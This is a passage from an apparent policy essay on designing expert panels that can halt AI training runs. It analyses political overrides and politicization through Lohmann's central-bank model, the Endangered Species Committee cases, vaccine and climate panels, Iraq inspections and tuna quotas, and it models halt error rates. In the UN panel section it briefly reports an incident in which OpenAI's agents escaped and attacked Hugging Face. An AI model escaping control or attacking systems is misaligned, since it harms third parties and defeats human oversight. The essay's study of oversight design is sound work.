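A simplified version needs only a few symbols. Let π be inflation, and let *A* be the inflation rate that would bring output up to the government's target. *A* is small in an ordinary year and large in a recession. The government's loss is

π² + *w*(π − *A*)²,

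where *w* is the weight it puts on output. Its favorite inflation rate is therefore π_G = *wA* / (1 + *w*). The banker uses the same formula with a smaller weight and prefers a lower rate. If the banker sets some other rate π, the government loses an extra (1 + *w*)(π − π_G)², and it will override once that exceeds *c*. So it puts up with any rate within √(*c* / (1 + *w*)) of its own favorite.

Suppose the government's weight is 1, the banker's is one third, and *c* is 2. The government then tolerates a gap of one percentage point. In an ordinary year with *A* = 2, the government wants 1 percent inflation and the banker wants 0.5 percent. The gap is half a point, so the banker decides freely. In a recession with *A* = 8, the government wants 4 percent and the banker wants 2 percent. The banker sets 3 percent, which is just close enough to prevent an override.

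If the government could override the banker without penalty, the banker would always have to do what the government wanted, and appointing a tough banker would achieve nothing. If the penalty were prohibitive, the banker would hold inflation at 2 percent in the recession, and the government's extra loss would be 8 instead of 2. A moderate penalty gets most of the benefit of both arrangements, because the banker gives way only in severe recessions, and these are rare enough that the concessions raise expected inflation only a little. Lohmann proves that the government does best with a banker more averse to inflation than it is, and a penalty above zero but low enough that the threat of an override still influences the banker.

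In the model, the override never happens, because the banker always gives way in time. The three countries' record of no directions fits that explanation, but it would also fit if banks and governments never disagreed very much, or if the power was so damaging to use that everyone ignored it. We can't tell from the number of uses which of these is true.

### What changes when the choice is yes or no

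The earlier arithmetic for a halt can include this cost. As before, *p* is the probability of danger, while *M* and *F*, the harms of a missed and a mistaken halt, are now the politicians' own estimates. Keeping the halt has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and cancelling it has one of *p* × *M* plus the cost of the override. They let the halt stand whenever

*p* ≥ (*F* − *c*) / (*F* + *M*).

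Suppose the politicians think both mistakes are equally bad and count each as 1. With no penalty for overriding, they would keep only halts where the probability was at least 50 percent. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 40 percent, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 25 percent. The nine scientists' finding, at 30 percent, would stand with a penalty of 0.5 but not with 0.2. With a penalty of 1, every finding would stand, including one with no evidence behind it.

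Lohmann's banker could move from 2 percent to 3 percent and keep most of what it wanted. A panel that has to answer yes or no can compromise only by changing its finding. If it expects politicians to cancel the halt, it may find that the model has not reached the trigger, and the public would then see neither an override nor a disagreement. A law could give the panel some room to compromise by letting it issue milder orders, such as a two-week pause for more tests or a cap on further computing power for the run.

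Two other assumptions look shaky for AI. The model's government sees the state of the economy as well as the banker does, but politicians would learn *p* mostly from the panel, which could report 60 percent when it believed 30. Monetary policy is also much easier to correct than a missed halt, since a central bank can raise rates the next month.

The penalty for overriding, *c*, may be the weakest point. A government that overruled its central bank would risk investors selling its bonds the same day, but investors in AI companies would probably welcome the cancellation of a halt. Having to give public reasons would still embarrass a government if voters cared about the danger, but *c* would vary from case to case and could be lowest when the most money depended on the training run.

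### The Endangered Species Committee

American wildlife law uses a more elaborate procedure to make overrides difficult. Before a federal agency builds, funds or licenses something that may harm a protected species, it must consult government biologists. If they conclude that the project is likely to jeopardize the species and the agency can't or won't adopt a safer alternative, the project has to stop. Since 1978, a committee of senior officials has been able to exempt such projects. People call it the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species survives.

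The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, names six officials to the committee: the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the army, the heads of the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chair of the president's economic advisers. The president appoints another member from each affected state. An exemption needs at least five votes, and members must vote in person, so a secretary can't avoid responsibility by sending a deputy. All meetings and records are open to the public.

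The committee votes after a formal hearing and a written report. To exempt a project, it must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of courses that would spare the species, and that it matters regionally or nationally. It must also order measures to limit the damage, at the applicant's expense. The Secretary of the Interior has 20 days to screen an application and another 140 to report, and the committee then has 30 days to decide, for a total of 190 days unless the parties agree to extend the earlier stages. The project stays blocked during the process, and remains blocked if fewer than five members vote to exempt it.

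Two smaller rules would be useful in an AI law. An applicant can't get an exemption if, during the consultation, it made irreversible commitments that closed off safer alternatives. The same rule would prevent an AI company from rushing through most of a training run during a dispute and then arguing that a halt would waste the money. The Secretary of State can also stop the committee from considering an application by certifying that the exemption would violate a treaty. If there were an international agreement on AI, a similar rule would stop a domestic committee from cancelling a halt the country had promised to respect.

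### Tellico Dam

Congress created the committee in response to a 1978 Supreme Court decision that stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because its reservoir would destroy the only known home of the snail darter, a small fish. Congress ordered the committee to decide quickly on Tellico and on Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that threatened the habitat of whooping cranes.

On 23 January 1979 the committee exempted Grayrocks, on condition that its builders limit their water use and pay for a $7.5 million fund to protect the cranes' habitat. It voted seven to none against exempting Tellico. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the staff had found that finishing the reservoir and partly removing the dam had comparable costs and benefits. The dam's benefits therefore didn't "clearly outweigh" those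 of the alternative. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam was 95 percent complete and that finishing it would still cost more than it was worth.

The dam's supporters went back to Congress. The House added an exemption to its energy and water spending bill by voice vote, without debate or most members' knowledge, according to the *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979) by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. In August the House voted 258 to 156 to keep the exemption, and the Senate later accepted it by 48 to 44. President Carter had opposed the exemption but signed the bill. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-69* (1979) directed the Tennessee Valley Authority to complete the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act "or any other law".

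The committee's refusal lasted eight months. To grant an exemption, its members had needed a report, specific findings and five votes in public. Congress overrode them with only a proviso in a bill that legislators wanted to pass for other reasons. Nobody in Congress could have counted on the fish surviving in 1979, but biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government took the species off the protected list in 2022.

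### The spotted owl and calls from the White House

The next case concerned logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. In May 1992 the committee voted five to two to exempt thirteen of forty-four timber sales in western Oregon. An exemption required five votes, so one changed vote would have kept all forty-four sales blocked.

Two news agencies had reported a week earlier that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. A lawyer for the environmental groups that sued said under oath that, according to administration sources, the pressure might have changed at least one vote. The committee neither admitted nor denied it.

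The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in February 1993 that such contacts would be illegal. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee*, Reinhardt (1993) reasoned that the committee works like a court because it decides particular cases on a record after a hearing, and that the law forbids private approaches to people who make such decisions. The government argued that the president was only supervising subordinates. Judge Reinhardt answered that nobody is more likely than the president to sway an agency, and that secret arguments would make the public hearing pointless.

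The court sent the case back without cancelling the exemption, so that an administrative judge could establish what the White House had said and to whom. An injunction was already blocking the sales, and the government eventually withdrew its request (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). The lawsuit therefore delayed matters long enough for a change of government, without any ruling on the owls.

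The decision may be less secure now because Reinhardt relied partly on *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A court could still hold that officials deciding on a record must disclose what the president told them, but an administration would have a better argument against that than it had in 1993.

### The 2026 exemption for oil and gas

The committee did not meet again until 31 March 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had asked for the exemption eighteen days earlier, during the war with Iran. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, had sued to prevent the meeting, but a judge let it go ahead, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*.

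The committee could act this quickly because, under section 7(j) of the statute, it "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Nobody had used this provision before. According to the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the members concluded that they had to grant the exemption and that the ordinary application process and standards did not apply. They held no formal hearing and made no finding that alternatives were lacking. All six officials voted in favor, and no state representative signed the order.

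The government's biologists had not stopped the drilling, either. They found in 2025 that it could jeopardize the Rice's whale, of which about fifty remain, unless companies took precautions such as measures to keep ships from hitting the whales. Companies had been following these rules. Hegseth worried that environmental groups might persuade a court to strike down the biologists' opinion, which would remove the legal basis for drilling. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* notes that Hegseth acknowledged there was no halt at the time but wanted to remove the threat of one in advance.

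The exemption is also broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that the exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and the underlying opinion considered activity over the forty-year life of a lease. The order keeps the existing precautions, but the Harvard program doubts that anyone could enforce them under the Endangered Species Act.

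Opponents have spent most of the time since then arguing about where to sue. NRDC (2026) contended that the special route through the appeals courts covers only decisions made on a formal record, which the committee had skipped, so an ordinary trial court should hear the case. Trial judges rejected that argument three times in November 2026, but these rulings did not settle whether the exemption was legal, Mike-DefendAnimals (2026) reports in *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*. The appeals are now before a single court in the South. A judge in Maryland dismissed a separate case about whether the biologists' opinion was good enough, because the exemption had made it moot, according to Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*.

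An AI law would almost certainly contain a national security exception, which governments could invoke for nearly any large training run. Hegseth had to sign a public document giving reasons, but that requirement did not make the override difficult. A safer exception would still require a hearing, in secret if necessary, and would expire after a few weeks unless the committee voted freely to extend it.

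### The health secretary and emergency contraception

Sometimes a single official can override an expert finding. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let pharmacies sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, to women and girls of any age without a prescription. The Guttmacher Institute's *HHS Secretary Kathleen Sebelius Overrides FDA Decision* quotes a statement by the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, who found "adequate and reasonable, well-supported and science-based evidence" that this was safe. On 7 December Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, directed the agency not to allow these sales.

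Secretary Sebelius published her reasons for the override. She did not think the company's studies, which tested whether customers understood the label and used the drug properly, had enough data to support sales to all girls of reproductive age (SCVNews, 2011). Hamburg published a statement the same day that made the agency's disagreement public but accepted that Congress had given the final decision to the Secretary.

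Sebelius has a decent defense. How much evidence to require before selling a drug to eleven-year-olds depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, and by Rudner's argument that is a value judgment, which a politician is entitled to make. But her reasons had to withstand hostile scrutiny. President Obama defended the decision by suggesting that the drug could harm a child who misused it, and Judge Edward Korman observed, in an opinion quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that Sebelius had not made that claim.

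In April 2013, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Judge Korman ordered the FDA to make this type of contraceptive available without a prescription or age limit within thirty days. He called the Secretary's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The government asked for a delay and lost. It dropped its appeal in July, after Korman accepted the FDA's offer to allow unrestricted sales of only Plan B One-Step, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*.

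Judge Korman could reach this conclusion because both sides had written down their views. He could enforce what the FDA's own scientists had wanted and did not need to decide for himself whether the drug was safe. If Sebelius had telephoned Hamburg in November and the agency had then announced that the data were inadequate, the plaintiffs would have had a much harder case.

But the judgment came sixteen months after the override. That was a long wait for a contraceptive, though the court could still make the drug available. If a minister cancelled a halt on AI training and a judge restored it sixteen months later, the company would have finished the model long before.

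### Which requirements changed the outcome

The American cases differ enough to show what each requirement contributed, though five decisions are a small sample.

| Decision | Published reasons | Formal record | Who had to agree | Court review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico, committee (1979) | Yes | Staff report and findings | Five of seven members | Available | Exemption refused |
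| Tellico, Congress (1979) | None required | None required | Both chambers and the president | Dam exempt from other laws | Dam completed |
| Spotted owl (1992) | Yes | Hearing, possibly with secret contacts | Five of seven members | Further hearing ordered | Request withdrawn |
| Gulf oil and gas (2026) | Yes | No hearing | Defense secretary, then a vote members considered compulsory | Undecided after eight months | Exemption in force |
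| Plan B (2011) | Yes | The FDA's scientific review | One secretary | Override reversed after 16 months | Drug on open sale |

Having to give written reasons did not stop Hegseth or Sebelius. The reasons mattered in the Plan B case because a judge could compare them with the FDA's findings. Naming the decider also had limited effect. Sebelius's name was on the decision, but the president publicly supported it, and it isn't obvious that either lost voters' support. Naming the person probably deters an override only when the public would dislike it, as with a treasurer whose override caused inflation.

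The record had more effect, at least when the law attached a test to it. The committee refused over Tellico because its staff had written down a comparison of costs and benefits that members could hardly ignore. An equivalent rule for AI would require politicians to find, on the evidence before the panel, that the benefits of continuing the run clearly outweigh those of waiting.

The requirement of five votes out of seven has never been the reason an exemption failed, although a requirement of six would have blocked the one in 1992. The rule is a weaker check than it looks when the same president appoints every voter, as the unanimous vote in 2026 suggests. It would be stronger if the opposition in Congress chose two or three of the members.

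Courts had the most power over the result but were the slowest to act. Their review would protect a halt to AI training only if the halt stayed in force until a judge had at least looked at the override. A law could delay every override by, say, fourteen days and let the court extend the delay once.

All these requirements bind only the officials who use the procedure. In Lohmann's terms, *c* is the cost of the easiest route available, which was a spending bill for Tellico and a letter from the defense secretary for the Gulf. Congress could write an AI law that rules out routes like the letter, but it can't rule out a later spending bill, because no Congress can stop a later one from changing the law.

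## How political control changes the findings themselves

An override leaves evidence, as Sebelius's did in the Plan B case. A government that shapes a finding before it is published doesn't need an override, and outsiders may have nothing to compare the decision with. The government can choose the experts, control their funding and access, or edit their text. Experts may also soften or strengthen a finding because of the reaction they expect. All of this is hard to detect because it can look like an honest change of scientific opinion.

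### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices is a panel of outside experts that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. If the CDC adopts its recommendations, insurers must cover the vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of many vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy accused the committee of conflicts of interest. His department also pointed out that the Biden administration had appointed every member, and that the new administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Members serve overlapping terms so that the committee changes slowly, but Kennedy avoided that constraint by ending all the terms at once.

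The new committee soon voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and weakened the recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines. In December 2025 it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby, a policy dating from 1991. The American Academy of Pediatrics, whose experts Kennedy had not chosen, had the same studies and continued to recommend the shot. This is good evidence that the change in membership caused the change in advice. It doesn't show that anyone pressured the new members, who may have believed everything they voted for, because a government can choose people who already agree with it.

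In August 2025, the White House also dismissed Susan Monarez, the CDC director, who had to approve the committee's recommendations. She had been in office for less than a month. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she commit in advance to approving whatever the committee recommended. Kennedy denied this.

Medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and set aside the committee's votes. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy found Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy also blocked the CDC's January cut to the number of routine childhood vaccines. The administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing in October, the chief judge of the appeals court complained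 that Murphy had not explained what authorized him to block them. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

The lawsuit reversed the votes after nine months but left the country without a working committee. Raymond reports that the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings, because it lacked a quorum and the administration expected a court fight over any new members. President Trump responded to a legal setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. An AI panel without a quorum could not make a finding about any new training run, so a company trying to avoid a halt would benefit from the litigation whichever side won. Still, the plaintiffs had a case only because the law set a standard for membership. An AI law could set a more precise one, such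 as a minimum number of members who have evaluated dangerous capabilities themselves.

### Cutting money and access

In 1993 a CDC-funded study found that people who kept a gun at home were almost three times as likely to be killed there. The gun lobby campaigned against the center responsible. In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control" and cut $2.6 million from the center's budget, the amount the center had spent on gun research the year before. The CDC almost entirely stopped funding the research, though Congress had not forbidden it. New federal money did not arrive until the 2020 budget.

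A budget cut alone is weak evidence of politicization, because governments cut budgets for many reasons. Here the cut exactly matched the budget for the unwelcome research and came soon after the results. The CDC also gave up more than the law required, presumably because its managers feared losing more money. If an AI panel lost its funding for biological testing just after an alarming biological finding, that would raise the same suspicion, even if the panel's total budget didn't change.

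Restricting access to a model can suppress findings as effectively as cutting the evaluators' budget, and a company can do it without help from politicians. Evaluators cannot find a dangerous ability in a model they are not allowed to test properly. Withholding access therefore prevents a halt if the panel must show danger, but causes a halt if training can continue only once the panel has ruled danger out. A panel could publish how long each request for access took and how often companies or ministries refused, so that everyone could see a sudden rise in refusals after a critical finding.

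### Government approval of climate summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) openly gives governments a say in the wording of its short summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the full report and draft the summary. Governments then go through the draft line by line and must agree on every sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse any change that contradicts the full report.

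In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries such as China. Some governments objected, partly because they expected the groupings to influence the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and the figures were removed from the summary. The scientists kept them in the longer technical summary. Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had removed almost 75 percent of the text on that subject, and he suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

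Anecdotes like these may give a misleading picture of the whole process. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53 percent in recent reports. Cuts were exceptional, and happened when the subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. In the one summary Mach's team followed through every stage, the scientists made most of the changes before the final session, in response to written comments. Word counts can't show whether the added text weakened the message, but they suggest that governments don't usually remove much of a summary's content.

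The deletions in Berlin also have a serious defense. How to group countries is partly a political choice, and a chart that groups them by income makes different governments look responsible than a chart of emissions per person or since 1850. On this view, the governments objected to a judgment that the scientists had no special authority to make. Showing several groupings would have been a better response, but the need for consensus made it easier to show none.

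The main argument for approval is that it commits governments to the content. A minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the minister's own delegation accepted, and negotiators can use the same text as common ground. The drawback is that approval takes time. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

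This arrangement would suit a general report on AI risks better than a finding about one training run. Governments can remove true sentences from a climate summary even if the scientists object, but the scientists can block false ones, so political editing mostly consists of omissions. A climate summary can lose a figure and still be useful. A finding that a model has reached the trigger is a single sentence, so letting each government strike it out would give each one a veto.

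### Ebola and the fear of a hostile reaction

In Lohmann's model, a central banker gives way before the government has to override anything. The World Health Organization (WHO) seems to have behaved similarly during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Its Director-General can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts. Doctors Without Borders warned in June 2014 that the epidemic was out of control. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene the committee until August. She declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly a thousand people had died.

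The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and documents in which WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency in June. They worried that a declaration might anger the affected countries, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. According to one document, governments could see it as a "hostile act". The WHO denied that politics had determined the timing.

Some of these concerns were reasonable. A declaration could have led other countries to close their borders, and the WHO needed the affected governments to let its doctors in. But these were reasons to choose a particular response, and didn't affect whether the epidemic was an emergency. The Director-General was responsible for deciding both, and avoided choosing a response by delaying the decision on whether there was an emergency. An AI panel might likewise keep asking for more tests if its finding would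 automatically stop a multibillion-dollar training run.

Without leaked emails, this behavior is very hard to prove, because the experts never write the finding they would otherwise have made. The most useful evidence is a difference between what they believed privately and what they published. A pattern of timing, such as findings that regularly arrive just after elections or summits, would be weaker evidence.

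### Iraq and pressure toward alarm

Political pressure can also make experts overstate a danger. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and could not return for four years, so American intelligence agencies had to rely largely on old data, satellite images and defectors. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the nuclear case compelling, but the public version of the assessment did not mention the bureau's dissent.

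Inspectors returned that November. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA led the nuclear inspections. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, which helped the governments arguing for war. But on 7 March ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program. He also said documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix asked for a few more months. Vice President Dick Cheney declared on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began days later. An American-led search team then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

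Blix told *The Guardian* in June 2003 that the Bush administration had pressured the inspectors to use more damning language. The inspectors seem to have resisted, probably because they reported publicly and answered to the whole Security Council, some of whose members opposed the war. The intelligence agencies answered to one government. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence of politicians pressing analysts to change their judgments, but that the analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". An outsider would see roughly the same thing if analysts had anticipated what their government wanted to hear.

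The analysts could also have been overcorrecting in good faith. Before the 1991 Gulf War, both the IAEA and Western intelligence had missed how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced, and they did not want to repeat the mistake. One way to distinguish fear of another mistake from fear of the president is to check whether the same analysts also exaggerated threats that the White House had no interest in. Another is to compare experts with different employers, as with the vaccine committee.

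The United States had already helped to remove the head of another inspectorate. José Bustani, the first Director-General of the OPCW, had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed him mid-term by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani believes it feared that inspections would weaken its case for war. An international labor tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

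Some governments and companies would welcome exaggerated findings about AI's dangers. China would gain if an American training run were halted by mistake, and a company that had fallen behind would gain if a competitor's run were. A panel that wanted a larger budget could also benefit from frightening people. Safeguards that only protect experts from pressure to reassure would not prevent such exaggeration.

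### Atlantic bluefin tuna and the gap between advice and decision

Politicization is easiest to measure when the experts give a number and politicians then choose another. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas works this way. Its scientists advise how much fish countries can catch, and its member governments set the quota. For the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean stock of bluefin tuna, the gap can be calculated as

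(quota − advice) / advice.

| Year | Highest catch scientists advised (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 15,000 | 29,500 | +97% |
| 2009 | 15,000 | 22,000 | +47% |
| 2010 | 15,000 | 13,500 | −10% |
| 2023 | 40,570 | 40,570 | 0% |

The early quotas were part of the problem, but fleets also ignored them. The scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, more than twice the quota. In 2008, independent reviewers appointed by the commission wrote that its management of the fishery was widely regarded as "an international disgrace".

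In November 2009, after Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in the fish under the treaty on endangered species, the commission cut the 2010 quota from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. The ban would have ended exports to Japan, by far the biggest market. It failed in March 2010, but quotas stayed low for several years and enforcement improved. The stock recovered, helped by some good breeding years, and in 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern". So governments that had ignored their scientists started following their advice within a couple of years, once ignoring it put exports at risk.

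The same measure can be applied to many decisions. In *Landing the blame* (2016), Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that European fisheries ministers set quotas about 20 percent above scientific advice on average between 2001 and 2015, and that the excess shrank over the period. A sensible disagreement about jobs or prices might explain a single gap, but it less easily explains gaps that are nearly always in the same direction. Ministers could still defend these by saying that they consistently prefer present income to future fish stocks.

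However, a gap of zero can mean either that politicians follow the advice or that advisers have learned to recommend what politicians want. The gap for bluefin tuna in 2023 had a more encouraging explanation. Governments had agreed the year before on a formula that converts stock data into a quota, so they argued about goals and acceptable risks before they knew the result. An AI law that fixed the panel's cutoff in advance would do something similar.

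Measuring the gap for AI halts would be harder, because a halt is a yes-or-no decision and there might be only a few in a decade. Researchers could record the panel's probability for each finding and whether politicians accepted it. It would be suspicious if politicians cancelled a halt at 60 percent for a domestic company but confirmed one at 30 percent for a foreign company. Smaller decisions, such as requests for extra tests or access to a model, would provide more data.

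### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The closest thing to a global expert body on AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 without a vote. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for forty members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a full list of members, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest both before and after appointment.

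The Secretary-General chose the panel's forty members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, the Inquirer reported. The United States demanded a vote on the appointments in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States also complained that the selection was not transparent and refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

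The panel has no binding authority. Its reports summarize existing research, must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may not cover military AI. The United Nations describes the panel as an "early-warning system", but governments don't have to respond to its warnings. The panel also can't demand access to models, so it depends on what companies, evaluators and academics publish.

Within those limits, the panel has been fast and fairly blunt. Its members wrote their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. The panel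 decided on the content without government approval. The report represents a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

In September the panel published its first short brief, on the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, called the incident a real case of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and said the traditional model of safeguards "is unravelling". The brief itself does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel released it unedited, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The timing was good for getting their attention, but critics could fairly ask whether it left enough time for review, especially as the Council on Foreign Relations notes that these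 briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Governments received the July report politely, but they mostly wanted the UN to help them build their own AI capacity. They had ranked this first in consultations before the UN conference in Geneva where the panel presented the report, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) reports that participants in a July dialogue of AI policy experts had a mixed but broadly constructive view of the report and the conference. In Tech Policy Press, five researchers argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

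The panel's independence has some weak points. Four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The resolution set no rules for writing reports or settling disagreements, so Britain asked the members to agree on rules and publish them. The UN supports the panel from existing resources, topped up by voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. These contributions must be made public. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at the session that begins in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, so the members will be writing it for governments that could soon afterwards decide whether the panel continues.

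### Safeguards for an AI panel

Fixed terms slow a takeover if they are staggered and nobody can end them early. Suppose the nine scientists in the hypothetical case estimate the probability of danger at 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 50 and 60 percent. The panel reports the median, 30 percent, and the law requires a finding of "reached" above 10 percent. A president then replaces the most worried members with people who always answer 1 percent. After two replacements the median is 20 percent, which still requires the finding. After a third it is 10 percent, which does not. If one seat falls vacant each year, this takes three years, longer than many training runs. If the president can dismiss members at will, it can be done immediately. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss at will the members of an American panel with the power to halt training, so staggered terms would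 protect an international panel better.

Separate funding addresses the kind of cut that ended the CDC's gun research, but the source of the money matters. A fee on each large training run would give the panel a reason to let runs continue, because a general halt would cut its income. A fixed annual levy on developers, paid several years ahead, would avoid that problem. Congress could still change the levy, but only by a public vote. In 2025 it voted to cut by almost half the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is funded outside the annual budget, can draw from the Federal Reserve.

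Publication before political review is probably the most valuable protection, because it preserves the evidence that the other protections rely on. If the panel publishes its finding when it sends it to the politicians, they can still reject it but can't edit it secretly. The inspectors' public reports on Iraq did not prevent the war, but they let everyone check later who had been right. However, governments would lose the sense of ownership that the IPCC's approval sessions create, and a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The panel could publish its conclusion, the probability it assigns and its general reasons, and give the sensitive test results only to cleared officials and a court.

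Publishing dissent would have helped readers in 2002, when the State Department bureau's doubts about Iraq's nuclear program were written down but not public. However, a government that wanted to cancel a justified halt could appoint one reliable skeptic and quote that member's dissent every time. Publishing all nine members' estimates, with reasons, would show when a dissenter was alone, though members might then worry about their job prospects in the industry.

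None of these measures directly detects experts who hold back because they expect to lose. To help detect this, each member could write down a probability before the panel meets and deposit it with an outside auditor, who would publish the figures without names a year later. If the members had privately put the danger at around 60 percent and then reported 30, they would need to explain the difference. They might have persuaded one another with good arguments, but those arguments should then appear in the minutes.

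## How each design changes missed halts, mistaken halts and delay

A panel that publishes exactly what it believes can still be wrong about a training run, and so can the politicians who review its finding. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows how errors combine when two fallible judges screen investment projects. An organization that requires both judges to approve a project accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones, than an organization that requires approval from only one.

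Ratification works like the stricter arrangement, because the experts and then the politicians must approve a halt. Override is not quite like the looser one, because politicians can't start a halt without an expert finding. But under override a halt goes ahead if the politicians do nothing, and in a simple model this accounts for the whole difference between the two designs.

### A model with two screens

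Let *p* be the probability that the panel reports the trigger when a run has really reached it, and *f* the probability that it reports the trigger when the run has not. (Earlier, *p* was the panel's estimate for a single run. Here it measures how often the panel catches a real danger.) The politicians fail to make a decision with probability *q*. When they do decide, they uphold the halt with probability *r* if the danger is real and *s* if it isn't. A real danger then leads to a halt with probability

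*p*(1 − *q*)*r* under ratification, and

*p*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*) under override.

For false alarms, *f* and *s* replace *p* and *r*.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI, so the inputs are illustrative. Suppose *p* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1, *q* = 0.4, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.3. Ratification stops a dangerous run with probability 0.432 and a harmless one with probability 0.018. Under override, those probabilities are 0.792 and 0.058.

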